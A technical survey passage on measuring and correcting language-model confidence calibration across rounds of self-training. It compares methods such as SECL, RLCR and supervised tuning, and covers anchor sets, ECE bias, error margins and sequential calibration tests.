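They prove that the map's calibration error *with respect to agreement* shrinks towards zero as calibration questions accumulate, whatever the original scores. The rate is slow: halving their bound takes at least 64 times as many questions. For correctness, they can offer only a sum of two errors. If C is the new confidence,

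|Pr(correct | C) − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |Pr(correct | C) − E[S | C]|.

More questions shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between how often answers are correct and how often they agree, and more unlabelled data does not reduce it. Majority-vote training increases this difference, and after the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, the map would assign near certainty to every answer.

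### Training stated confidence towards a self-check

Hedna and colleagues' own method, called SECL, changes the model's weights instead of fitting a map. It relies on the model's self-check being better calibrated than the confidence it states alongside its answer. For each question it trains on, SECL does the following:

1. The model answers and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9.
2. A frozen copy of the original model gives P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives, and a softmax with a temperature τ turns these into one relative score for the answer.
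3. If the two confidences differ by more than one digit, a small weight update moves the stated confidence part of the way towards the self-check.

SECL trains only after it detects a change in the type of question, so it trained on 6–26% of a stream of 2,000 questions. The table compares the original stated confidence, the self-check and the stated confidence after training.

| Model | ECE: stated, self-check, SECL | AUROC: stated, self-check, SECL |
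|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.065, 0.050 | 0.510, 0.694, 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225, 0.120, 0.083 | 0.684, 0.718, 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256, 0.141, 0.056 | 0.558, 0.650, 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251, 0.154, 0.110 | 0.600, 0.675, 0.521 |

SECL had the lowest ECE every time, but it worsened ranking in three of the four models, and the self-check ranked answers better than SECL in all four. A developer who needs to choose between answers would do better to use the self-check directly, though this takes six passes through the model per question instead of SECL's two to five.

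The claim that SECL needs no labels is doubtful. The self-check's ECE depends heavily on τ: for Llama 3.2-3B, it was 0.065 at τ = 0.7 and 0.247 at τ = 3.0. Hedna and colleagues say they set τ for each model family in exploratory runs, and each chosen value has the lowest ECE of the five they list, which can't be computed without correct answers. They also needed labels to choose these four models, which they picked because the self-check was better calibrated than the stated confidence. This was not true of Qwen 2.5-3B at any τ they tried.

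Calibration also depends heavily on the training target. In another experiment, replacing the self-check with agreement among ten samples raised Llama 3.2-3B's ECE to 0.432, far worse than before any training. The paper attributes this to overconfident agreement, but that explanation is incomplete, because agreement used directly as a score had an ECE of only 0.093 in the same paper. Whatever the cause, training towards an unlabelled signal can leave a model worse calibrated than no training at all.

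### Rewarding honest confidence during training

The opposing view is that calibration belongs in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) start from the usual reward in reinforcement learning, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence q. A correct answer gets the same reward at 10% confidence as at 99%, and so does a wrong answer, so nothing in the reward corrects q when it drifts.

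Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score:

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is the usual reward. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, and it is then p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the top score by writing an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

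Not every proper scoring rule works in this reward. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being correct earns about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. They also trained a second full-sized model on correctness labels to score the answers of the model trained with the usual reward.

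| Confidence score | HotpotQA: ECE, AUROC | Mathematics: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, usual reward | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.47 |
| Separate classifier, usual reward | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.10, 0.78 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.10, 0.67 |

Accuracy was almost the same with the usual reward as with RLCR, at 62–63% on HotpotQA and 73% on mathematics. With the usual reward, stated confidence ranked answers no better than chance. Recalibration depends on a good ranking, so an increasing map could have done little more than set every confidence to the average accuracy. RLCR restored both the ranking and the calibration.

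But in the mathematics column, the separate classifier, which adds confidence afterwards, matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better. Unlike a recalibration map, it reads the question and the answer, so it can add information that the original score lacks, but it requires a second large model.

RLCR had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions. On six other datasets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the classifier and 0.46 for the model trained with the usual reward. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, so calibration learned in training doesn't necessarily carry over to new kinds of question. RLCR's reward improved calibration more than its written reasoning about uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, RLCR without that reasoning had an ECE of 0.09, while adding the reasoning to the model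 with the usual reward only lowered its ECE to 0.34.

### Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues repaired confidence after reinforcement learning by training the model further. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 35,000 examples from seven tasks, including examples that ask whether an answer is correct. To avoid disturbing the model's style, they used its own solutions for mathematics and trivia, checked against reference answers. When they used the human-written mathematics solutions instead, the model's accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

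| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

The gap between the last two rows has a simple cause in the self-checks. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and the model says "yes, correct" with probability q. If it earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

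qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

The expected reward is linear in q, so whenever p is above 0.5, even at 0.51, the best choice is q = 1. In supervised tuning, by contrast, the loss is lowest at q = p. The trivia results fit this explanation. After reinforcement learning, average confidence was near 0 or near 1 in all ten confidence groups, although accuracy rose gradually from 14% to 96% across the groups.

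Supervised tuning made fixed confidence thresholds usable. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for trivia questions whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the look-up rate only from 25% to 31% in the original model, but from 2% to 84% in the tuned model.

A recalibration map might have achieved much of this improvement, but not the rise in AUROC, which suggests that the model learned to judge answers better. However, the training was much more demanding than recalibration, using tens of thousands of examples with trusted answers. The tests covered the same seven tasks as the training, so the study doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to other tasks.

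### A scoring rule applied to the model's own labels

RLCR and supervised tuning both use trusted answers. In a self-training loop without them, a developer could apply the same losses to the model's own labels, such as its verdicts or majority votes. Suppose the label is 1 if the model accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and the model accepts with probability ℓ. The expected Brier loss is then lowest when the confidence q equals ℓ. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards the model for honestly forecasting its own verdict, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

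A model that minimises this loss has a signed calibration gap of

Pr(accepted and wrong) − Pr(rejected and correct).

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the model accepts 55 of those and 25 of the 40 wrong ones. If its confidence is trained to match these verdicts perfectly, its mean confidence will be 0.80, which is 20 points too high. The model would still appear perfectly calibrated if tested against its own verdicts. The gap would be zero only if the model accepted as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones.

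Using these labels in the RLCR reward is worse, because they then influence the answers too. The expected reward becomes ℓ² − (q − ℓ)², which is highest when the model is certain to accept the answer and states 100% confidence, even if the answer is wrong.

A developer could correct for the bias by measuring how often the model accepts correct answers (a rate t) and wrong ones (a rate f). The true accuracy is then

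(ℓ − f)/(t − f),

where ℓ is now the overall acceptance rate. In the example, t is 55/60, f is 25/40, and the formula turns the acceptance rate of 80% back into an accuracy of 60%. But measuring t and f requires trusted answers, and both rates can change after every round, as the model learns to write answers that its own check accepts.

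## Measuring calibration across rounds of self-training

Correcting a self-trained model's confidence requires knowing how accurate its answers are now, and both accuracy and confidence can change in every round. A developer can measure them on an *anchor set*, a collection of questions with trusted answers that stays out of training. The protocol has six steps:

1. Collect the anchor questions and search the training data for copies of them.
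2. Before training starts, fit a map that calibrates the model's scores on the anchor set, then freeze it.
3. After every round, have the current model write and score new answers to all the anchor questions.
4. Apply the frozen map and record the signed calibration gap for all answers, for the answers the system would return, and for the answers it would train on.
5. Record the Brier score and measures of ranking beside the gap, and split the results by difficulty.
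6. Compare each round with the starting model question by question, with a margin of error.

### Checking the anchor set for leakage

A leaked anchor question can bias the gap in either direction. If the training data contains the correct answer, the model becomes more accurate on that question than on new ones, and the gap looks too small. If the model trains on its own wrong answer, its confidence in that answer rises, and the gap looks too large.

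The simplest way to check for overlap between training and test problems is to compare their text. Agnihotri and Kapoor removed every training problem whose normalised text matched a test problem. They also reported results excluding eight test problems that appeared in their calibration data.

However, comparing texts misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that matched test items in content but not in wording. They found such items for 76% of CodeForces and all of MBPP, two programming tests. Training on these duplicates also raised accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark, by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of duplication. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks.

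Deleting the leaked questions may not be enough if the rest of the anchor set comes from the same benchmark. Questions from a separate source are safer, but they may represent the training questions less well. Sumit and colleagues trained on trivia questions and tested on a general multiple-choice exam, so their results may not show how confidence drifted on trivia.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that also compares the meanings of texts. Its developers tested the search on more than 10,000 altered test questions, including paraphrases and translations, mixed with a similar number of unrelated items from the same fields. They removed 20,671 samples from their own training data, which made up only 0.09% of the data but matched questions from 22 of 30 benchmarks. One search before the first round is enough if the training questions never change, but the developer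 has to repeat it every round if the model also writes new questions.

### Drift from a calibrated start

Raw ECE can improve while training makes a model's confidence less trustworthy. Suppose a verifier is right 60% of the time, and its logit for "True" is always 4.05 higher than its logit for "False". Its raw confidence is 0.98, so its raw ECE is 0.38. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 lowers its confidence to 0.60, which matches its accuracy. Training then halves the difference between the logits without changing accuracy. Raw confidence falls to 0.88 and raw ECE to 0.28. But with the temperature still frozen at 10, confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so the model is now underconfident.

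The same thing happened in the experiments of Sumit and colleagues, whose starting model was about 39 points overconfident.

| Training loop | Change in raw ECE | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.015 | +0.049 |
| Two untruncated samples per question | −0.010 | −0.069 |
| Focal loss | −0.034 | −0.132 |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers | −0.072 | −0.190 |

The loop with reference answers had the best raw ECE of the four loops, and the standard loop had the worst. When measured from a calibrated start, the standard loop did better than the loop with reference answers. Raw ECE also does not show most of the standard loop's drift, because the starting model's raw confidence had little room to rise.

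The raw gap is still worth recording if users see raw scores, because they benefit when an overconfident model becomes less confident. The drift shows how training changed the model and whether a correction map fitted before training still works. The developer can freeze that map for measurement and still refit a second one for use.

Sumit and colleagues fitted a temperature on a random half of their 600 questions and measured the gap on the other half, so that they didn't test the map on the answers it was fitted to. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. For a true/false score, Platt scaling works better than a temperature because its shift parameter makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the fitting data. A temperature doesn't guarantee this, so the starting gap may not be zero, and the developer should subtract that gap from later readings.

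### Which answers to measure

Training changes the model's answers as well as its scores, so the current model has to answer the anchor questions again, with the same sampling settings as in the loop. Agnihotri and Kapoor likewise measured their judge on answers from the model being trained, whereas earlier work used fixed benchmarks.

A developer can separate changes in the verifier from changes in the answers by keeping the starting model's answers and having the new model score them too. The correctness of these old answers is fixed, so any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy on them comes from the verifier. If the gap rises only on the new answers, the model may have learned to write answers that it overrates when it checks them.

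Three groups of new answers need separate readings:

| Answers | How to form the group | What its gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | Every candidate for every anchor question | The general level of confidence |
| Selected | The candidate the system would return for each question | How far users can trust the scores they see |
| Admitted | Every candidate that passes the training filter | How many more wrong answers enter training than the scores suggest |

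The developer can't check the answers admitted to training, because the training questions have no trusted answers. Instead, the developer applies the same filter to the anchor answers, which are never used for training. If the anchor answers that pass have a mean confidence of 0.90 and a gap of +0.20, their accuracy is 0.70, so 30% of them are wrong. If the two sets of questions are similar, roughly 30% of the next round's training data is wrong too.

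The selected and admitted groups can start out overconfident because of selection alone, so only the change from the start is evidence about training.

### What to record beside the gap

Underconfidence on easy questions can cancel overconfidence on hard ones in the signed gap, but not in the Brier score. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but use the Brier score and a logarithmic score to choose between methods.

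The Brier score also changes with accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition falls from 0.240 to 0.188, and the Brier score improves by 0.05 even if reliability and resolution stay the same. Subtracting the uncertainty term from each round's Brier score removes this effect.

Both pooled and within-question AUROC are worth recording at each round. Within-question AUROC can be computed only on questions with both right and wrong candidates, and this set can shrink from round to round as the model's answers become more alike. Reporting the number of questions used, and comparing rounds on questions that qualify in both, keeps a change in the set from being mistaken for a change in ranking ability.

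Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers shows damage at the top of the ranking, where selection and filtering take most of their answers, but it is a noisy measure. With 600 answers, the top fifth contains 120, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 7 points. The fall from 87% to 80% in Sumit and colleagues' standard loop would be weak evidence if it came from one run. Average precision, which uses the whole ranking, gave clearer evidence in that loop.

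The developer should split the results by difficulty, measured by how often the starting model answered each question correctly. These groups have to stay fixed across rounds. If each round sorted the questions again, training could move a question from "hard" to "easy", and the groups would no longer be comparable. The samples used for sorting should also be separate from those used to measure the starting model's gap between confidence and accuracy, because some questions look hard only through bad luck in the samples used to sort them.

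### Ties in rounded scores

Rounding confidence scores can tie answers that were ranked apart, so a change in confidence can look like a change in ranking. In Sumit and colleagues' starting model, rounding could have tied the 283 most confident of the 600 answers.

Suppose 220 of those 283 answers are correct and 63 are wrong. The whole test has about 344 correct answers and 256 wrong ones, so 16% of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer fall inside the tied group. If exact scores would order 70% of these tied pairs correctly, counting them as ties lowers AUROC by about 0.03. Any training method that made the model less confident would spread the scores out and regain the 0.03 without improving the ranking. That gain is as large as the study's threshold for repeating a promising method.

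Using exact log-probabilities prevents this, as does using the difference between the two logits for P(True). Neither is available for stated confidence, so the developer should report how many distinct values the model used.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated verifier has a positive binned ECE, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling. Spread 600 answers evenly over ten bins, so that each bin holds 60. In a bin with confidence p, the measured accuracy misses p by an average of about

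0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/60).

Averaged over scores from 0 to 1, this gives an ECE of about 0.04 for 600 answers. The ECE is 0.02 for 2,400 answers and 0.08 for 150. The admitted group can easily shrink from 600 answers to 150 between rounds, which would raise its ECE by 0.04 with no change in calibration.

The bias may also explain part of the ECE of 0.074 that Sumit and colleagues measured for their calibrated starting model on held-out halves of 300 questions each. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of about 0.057 on that many questions.

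Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they could compute. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller with bins that held equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. It also affected which recalibration method looked best. For three of ten image classifiers, choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error. Their own version of ECE, which uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, gave the same method for seven.

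Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets errors cancel inside each bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers. The bound on the error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many answers. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. It uses one part to learn where scores are too high or too low and the other to measure by how much. Mistakes in the first step can only lower the estimate on average.

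The signed gap doesn't have this problem because it uses no bins or absolute values, so chance errors average out to zero. That makes it a better main measure than ECE for small anchor sets.

### How many labels the gap needs

The signed gap is the average of score minus outcome. The variance of that difference is the Brier score minus the squared gap, which gives a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √((Brier − gap²)/n)

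for n independent answers. A calibrated verifier's Brier score is at most 0.25. In that worst case, 600 labels fix the gap to within 0.04 and 2,400 to within 0.02. With a Brier score of 0.16, as for the calibrated verifier in the 100-answer example, about 400 and 1,550 are enough. Splitting 600 questions into three equal groups by difficulty raises the worst-case margin to 0.07 in each.

These numbers assume one answer per question. Several answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they contain less information than the same number of answers to different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that example, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of measured accuracy, but even unlimited sampling reduces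 it by at most two thirds.

In that example, ten answers to each of 600 questions give a margin of error of 2.5 points for accuracy. Treating the 6,000 answers as independent would give 1.3 points, which is far too small. Averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the margin from the 600 averages, corrects this. Related questions cause the same problem. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one computed as if the questions were independent.

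Comparing rounds on the same questions reduces the number of labels needed. If the score-minus-outcome values for a question have correlation ρ between two rounds, and variance σ² in each, the variance of the measured change is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

With 600 new questions each round, the correlation ρ is zero and the worst-case margin for the change is 0.057. Reusing the same 600 questions with a ρ of 0.5 reduces the margin to 0.040, which would take 1,200 questions per round if they were new each time. Miller points out that reusing questions reduces the margin whenever some of the same questions are hard for both models, which should be true of successive versions of one model. When answers can be graded automatically, reused questions also need no new human labels.

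Running the whole measurement twice on the starting model, where the true change is zero, shows how much the results vary from noise alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. Noise can shift accuracy by almost a percentage point. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one set of weights twice, they got accuracies of 74.85% and 73.90%, because their software didn't process batches identically each time.

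The same work on drift detection fixes in advance how large a change has to be to matter. This prevents the common mistake of reading "no significant drift" as "no drift". Suppose the developer decides that a drift below 0.02 is harmless. The data support calling the drift harmless only if the measured value, plus or minus its margin of error, stays between −0.02 and +0.02. A measured drift of zero with a margin of 0.04 doesn't meet that standard. Because a small anchor set gives a wide margin, it can reveal harmful drift but can't rule it out.

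All these margins describe one trained model. A claim about a training *method* also needs repeated training runs, since a different random seed would produce a different model.

### Testing after every round

If a developer tests for drift after every round at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of rounds. With independent data, it is 23% over five rounds and 40% over ten. Reusing the same questions makes the results more alike, which lowers these figures, but they stay above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the planned number of rounds. For five rounds, this widens each margin of error by about a third.

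The correction is no longer enough once the anchor results influence training. A developer who keeps whichever version has the smallest gap, or adjusts the loop until the gap closes, is fitting the model to the anchor set. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) compares the costs. To know accuracy to within ε in all of T rounds with probability 1 − δ, a set that never influences the next model needs

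ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²)

questions. If results do influence the next model, drawing a new set each round restores the guarantee but multiplies the total by T. For five rounds, a margin of 4 points and 95% confidence, the totals are about 1,660 and 8,280. Both are conservative because they hold for any distribution of outcomes.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for safely reusing one held-out set for many decisions. A simpler precaution is to split the anchor set, use one part to guide training, and keep the other unused until the end.

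Another problem is that an ordinary p-value is invalid if early results determine when to stop collecting labels. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. If she stops and tests the model then, her p-value is invalid, but if she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out.

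Their solution uses *e-values*, which can be thought of as the capital of a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against calibration at odds that would be fair if the forecasts were calibrated. If they are calibrated, she can't make money on average, and the chance that her capital *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every outcome and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as she has $20.

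Arnold and colleagues designed their tests for forecasts of numerical quantities. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a version for outcomes that are simply right or wrong. If the verifier's score is s and the sceptic believes the true probability is q, each answer multiplies her capital by

q/s if the answer is correct, and (1 − q)/(1 − s) if it is wrong.

Suppose the verifier always reports 0.8 and the sceptic suspects its accuracy is 0.7. A correct answer multiplies her capital by 0.875 and a wrong one by 1.5. If the verifier is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1. If only 70% of the answers are correct, her capital grows, and she can expect to reach $20 after a little over 100 answers. If accuracy is 75% and she bets on 75%, it takes about 400.

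The sceptic may multiply her winnings only if each score is calibrated given everything she has already seen. Using two candidates for the same question breaks this condition, because a wrong first answer makes a wrong second one more likely. Running a second round on the same anchor questions breaks it too. A practical compromise is to use one candidate per question, start again with $1 each round, and choose the bets without looking at earlier results for those questions. With five planned rounds, the threshold then rises from $20 to $100. If a score is exactly 1, a single wrong answer gives the sceptic infinite winnings, so rounding 0.9999999 up to 1 can be enough to make the test reject calibration.

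In simulations by Henzi and colleagues, their test had lower power than the classical Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed outcomes in bins. But the classical test's result depends heavily on how the bins are chosen. On one set of predictions of credit card defaults, reasonable choices of bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have chosen bins that led the test to either reject calibration or not.

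A developer who wants to estimate the size of the gap, not just detect it, can use a *confidence sequence*. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) shows how to compute an interval after each new observation so that, with a chosen probability, all the intervals contain the true mean. Score minus outcome always lies between −1 and 1, so the method applies to the signed gap as labels arrive.

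### Can the labels be avoided?

Mean confidence needs no labels, so the missing quantity is accuracy. The obvious substitute is agreement between the model's own samples. If the model gives answer k with probability pₖ, two samples agree with probability

Σₖ pₖ².

This formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an agreement of 0.82. Its accuracy is 90% if the first answer is right and 10% if the second is. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the agreement but can't show which answer is right.

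Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared models' agreement across samples with their accuracy, using 50 samples per question collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate. The participants didn't record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy.

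Better models may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary from sample to sample become much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stay as common or increase. The paper suggests detecting repeated errors from the internal activity of a second model, since different models often repeat different mistakes. This improved detection, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more when both are accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

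Another approach compares separate training runs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data and found that the two runs disagreed on unlabelled questions about as often as each was wrong. They traced this to calibration. Suppose a share hₖ of all possible training runs gives answer k to a question. Two random runs then agree with probability Σₖ hₖ². If these shares are calibrated, answer k is correct with probability hₖ, so a random run is also right with probability Σₖ hₖ².

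This reasoning is circular when used to monitor self-training, because it assumes calibration to estimate the accuracy needed to test calibration. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when we most need to estimate the error. Checking for this deterioration on new data requires labels.

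Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled data only to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of answers above it equals accuracy. They then estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data as the share of answers above the same threshold. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods when a fixed classifier was tested on new kinds of data, such as distorted images.

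Self-training changes the classifier. Suppose 60% of answers are correct at the start, and 60% score above a threshold of 0.7. Suppose training then raises the scores without changing the answers, so that 72% exceed the threshold. The method would show a 12-point gain, although accuracy is still 60% and the classifier has only become overconfident.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Unlabelled data show which inputs occur but not how often each answer to them is right, so two cases can have identical unlabelled data and different accuracies. Telling them apart requires an assumption about what stayed the same. In a self-training loop, the natural assumption is that a given score still means the same chance of being correct, but calibration drift violates this assumption.

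Measures that don't need labels are still useful as warning signs. A developer can easily track agreement and mean confidence on thousands of questions, then label more answers when either one rises sharply.

### Reading a three-round record

The following record is invented. It covers three rounds of measurement on 2,400 anchor questions, so the gaps have a margin of about 0.02.

| Measurement | Pooled AUROC | Gap, all samples | Gap, selected answers |
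|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0 | +0.05 |
| After one round | 0.80 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| After two rounds | 0.80 | +0.09 | +0.24 |

Before training, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero across all samples because the developer fitted the calibration map to make it zero. The selected answers, however, are already overconfident by 5 points. Since training hasn't started, this overconfidence comes from returning the highest-scoring candidate.

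*After one round*, the gap of +0.04 for all samples is twice the margin, so it is probably real. With 600 questions, it would have been borderline. The gap for selected answers has moved 7 points from its starting value, so users are more affected than the figure for all samples suggests. The AUROC doesn't reveal this drift because it measures only order, which is about as good overall as before. The evaluator still needs the within-question figure and the accuracy of the most confident fifth to rule out damage to the order within questions or among the most confident answers.

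After two rounds, the gap for selected answers has reached +0.24. If their mean confidence was 0.90 throughout, their accuracy was 85% before training, 78% after one round and 66% after two. With the scoring from the earlier threshold example, where a correct answer gains 3 points and a wrong one loses 7, the average score per selected answer fell from 1.5 points before training to 0.8 after one round and −0.4 after two. The system now does worse than one that returns nothing, although its AUROC has not changed.

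Next, the evaluator should have the current model score the starting model's answers. A gap of about +0.09 would mean that the verifier itself has become more confident. A gap near zero would suggest that the new answers are the cause, and the developer should then check which answers the training filter accepts. Refitting the calibration map on all samples would remove the +0.09 gap, but the scores for selected answers would probably still be too high, as they were before training. The scores shown to users need a separate map, fitted to selected answers from the anchor set and checked on questions not used to fit it.
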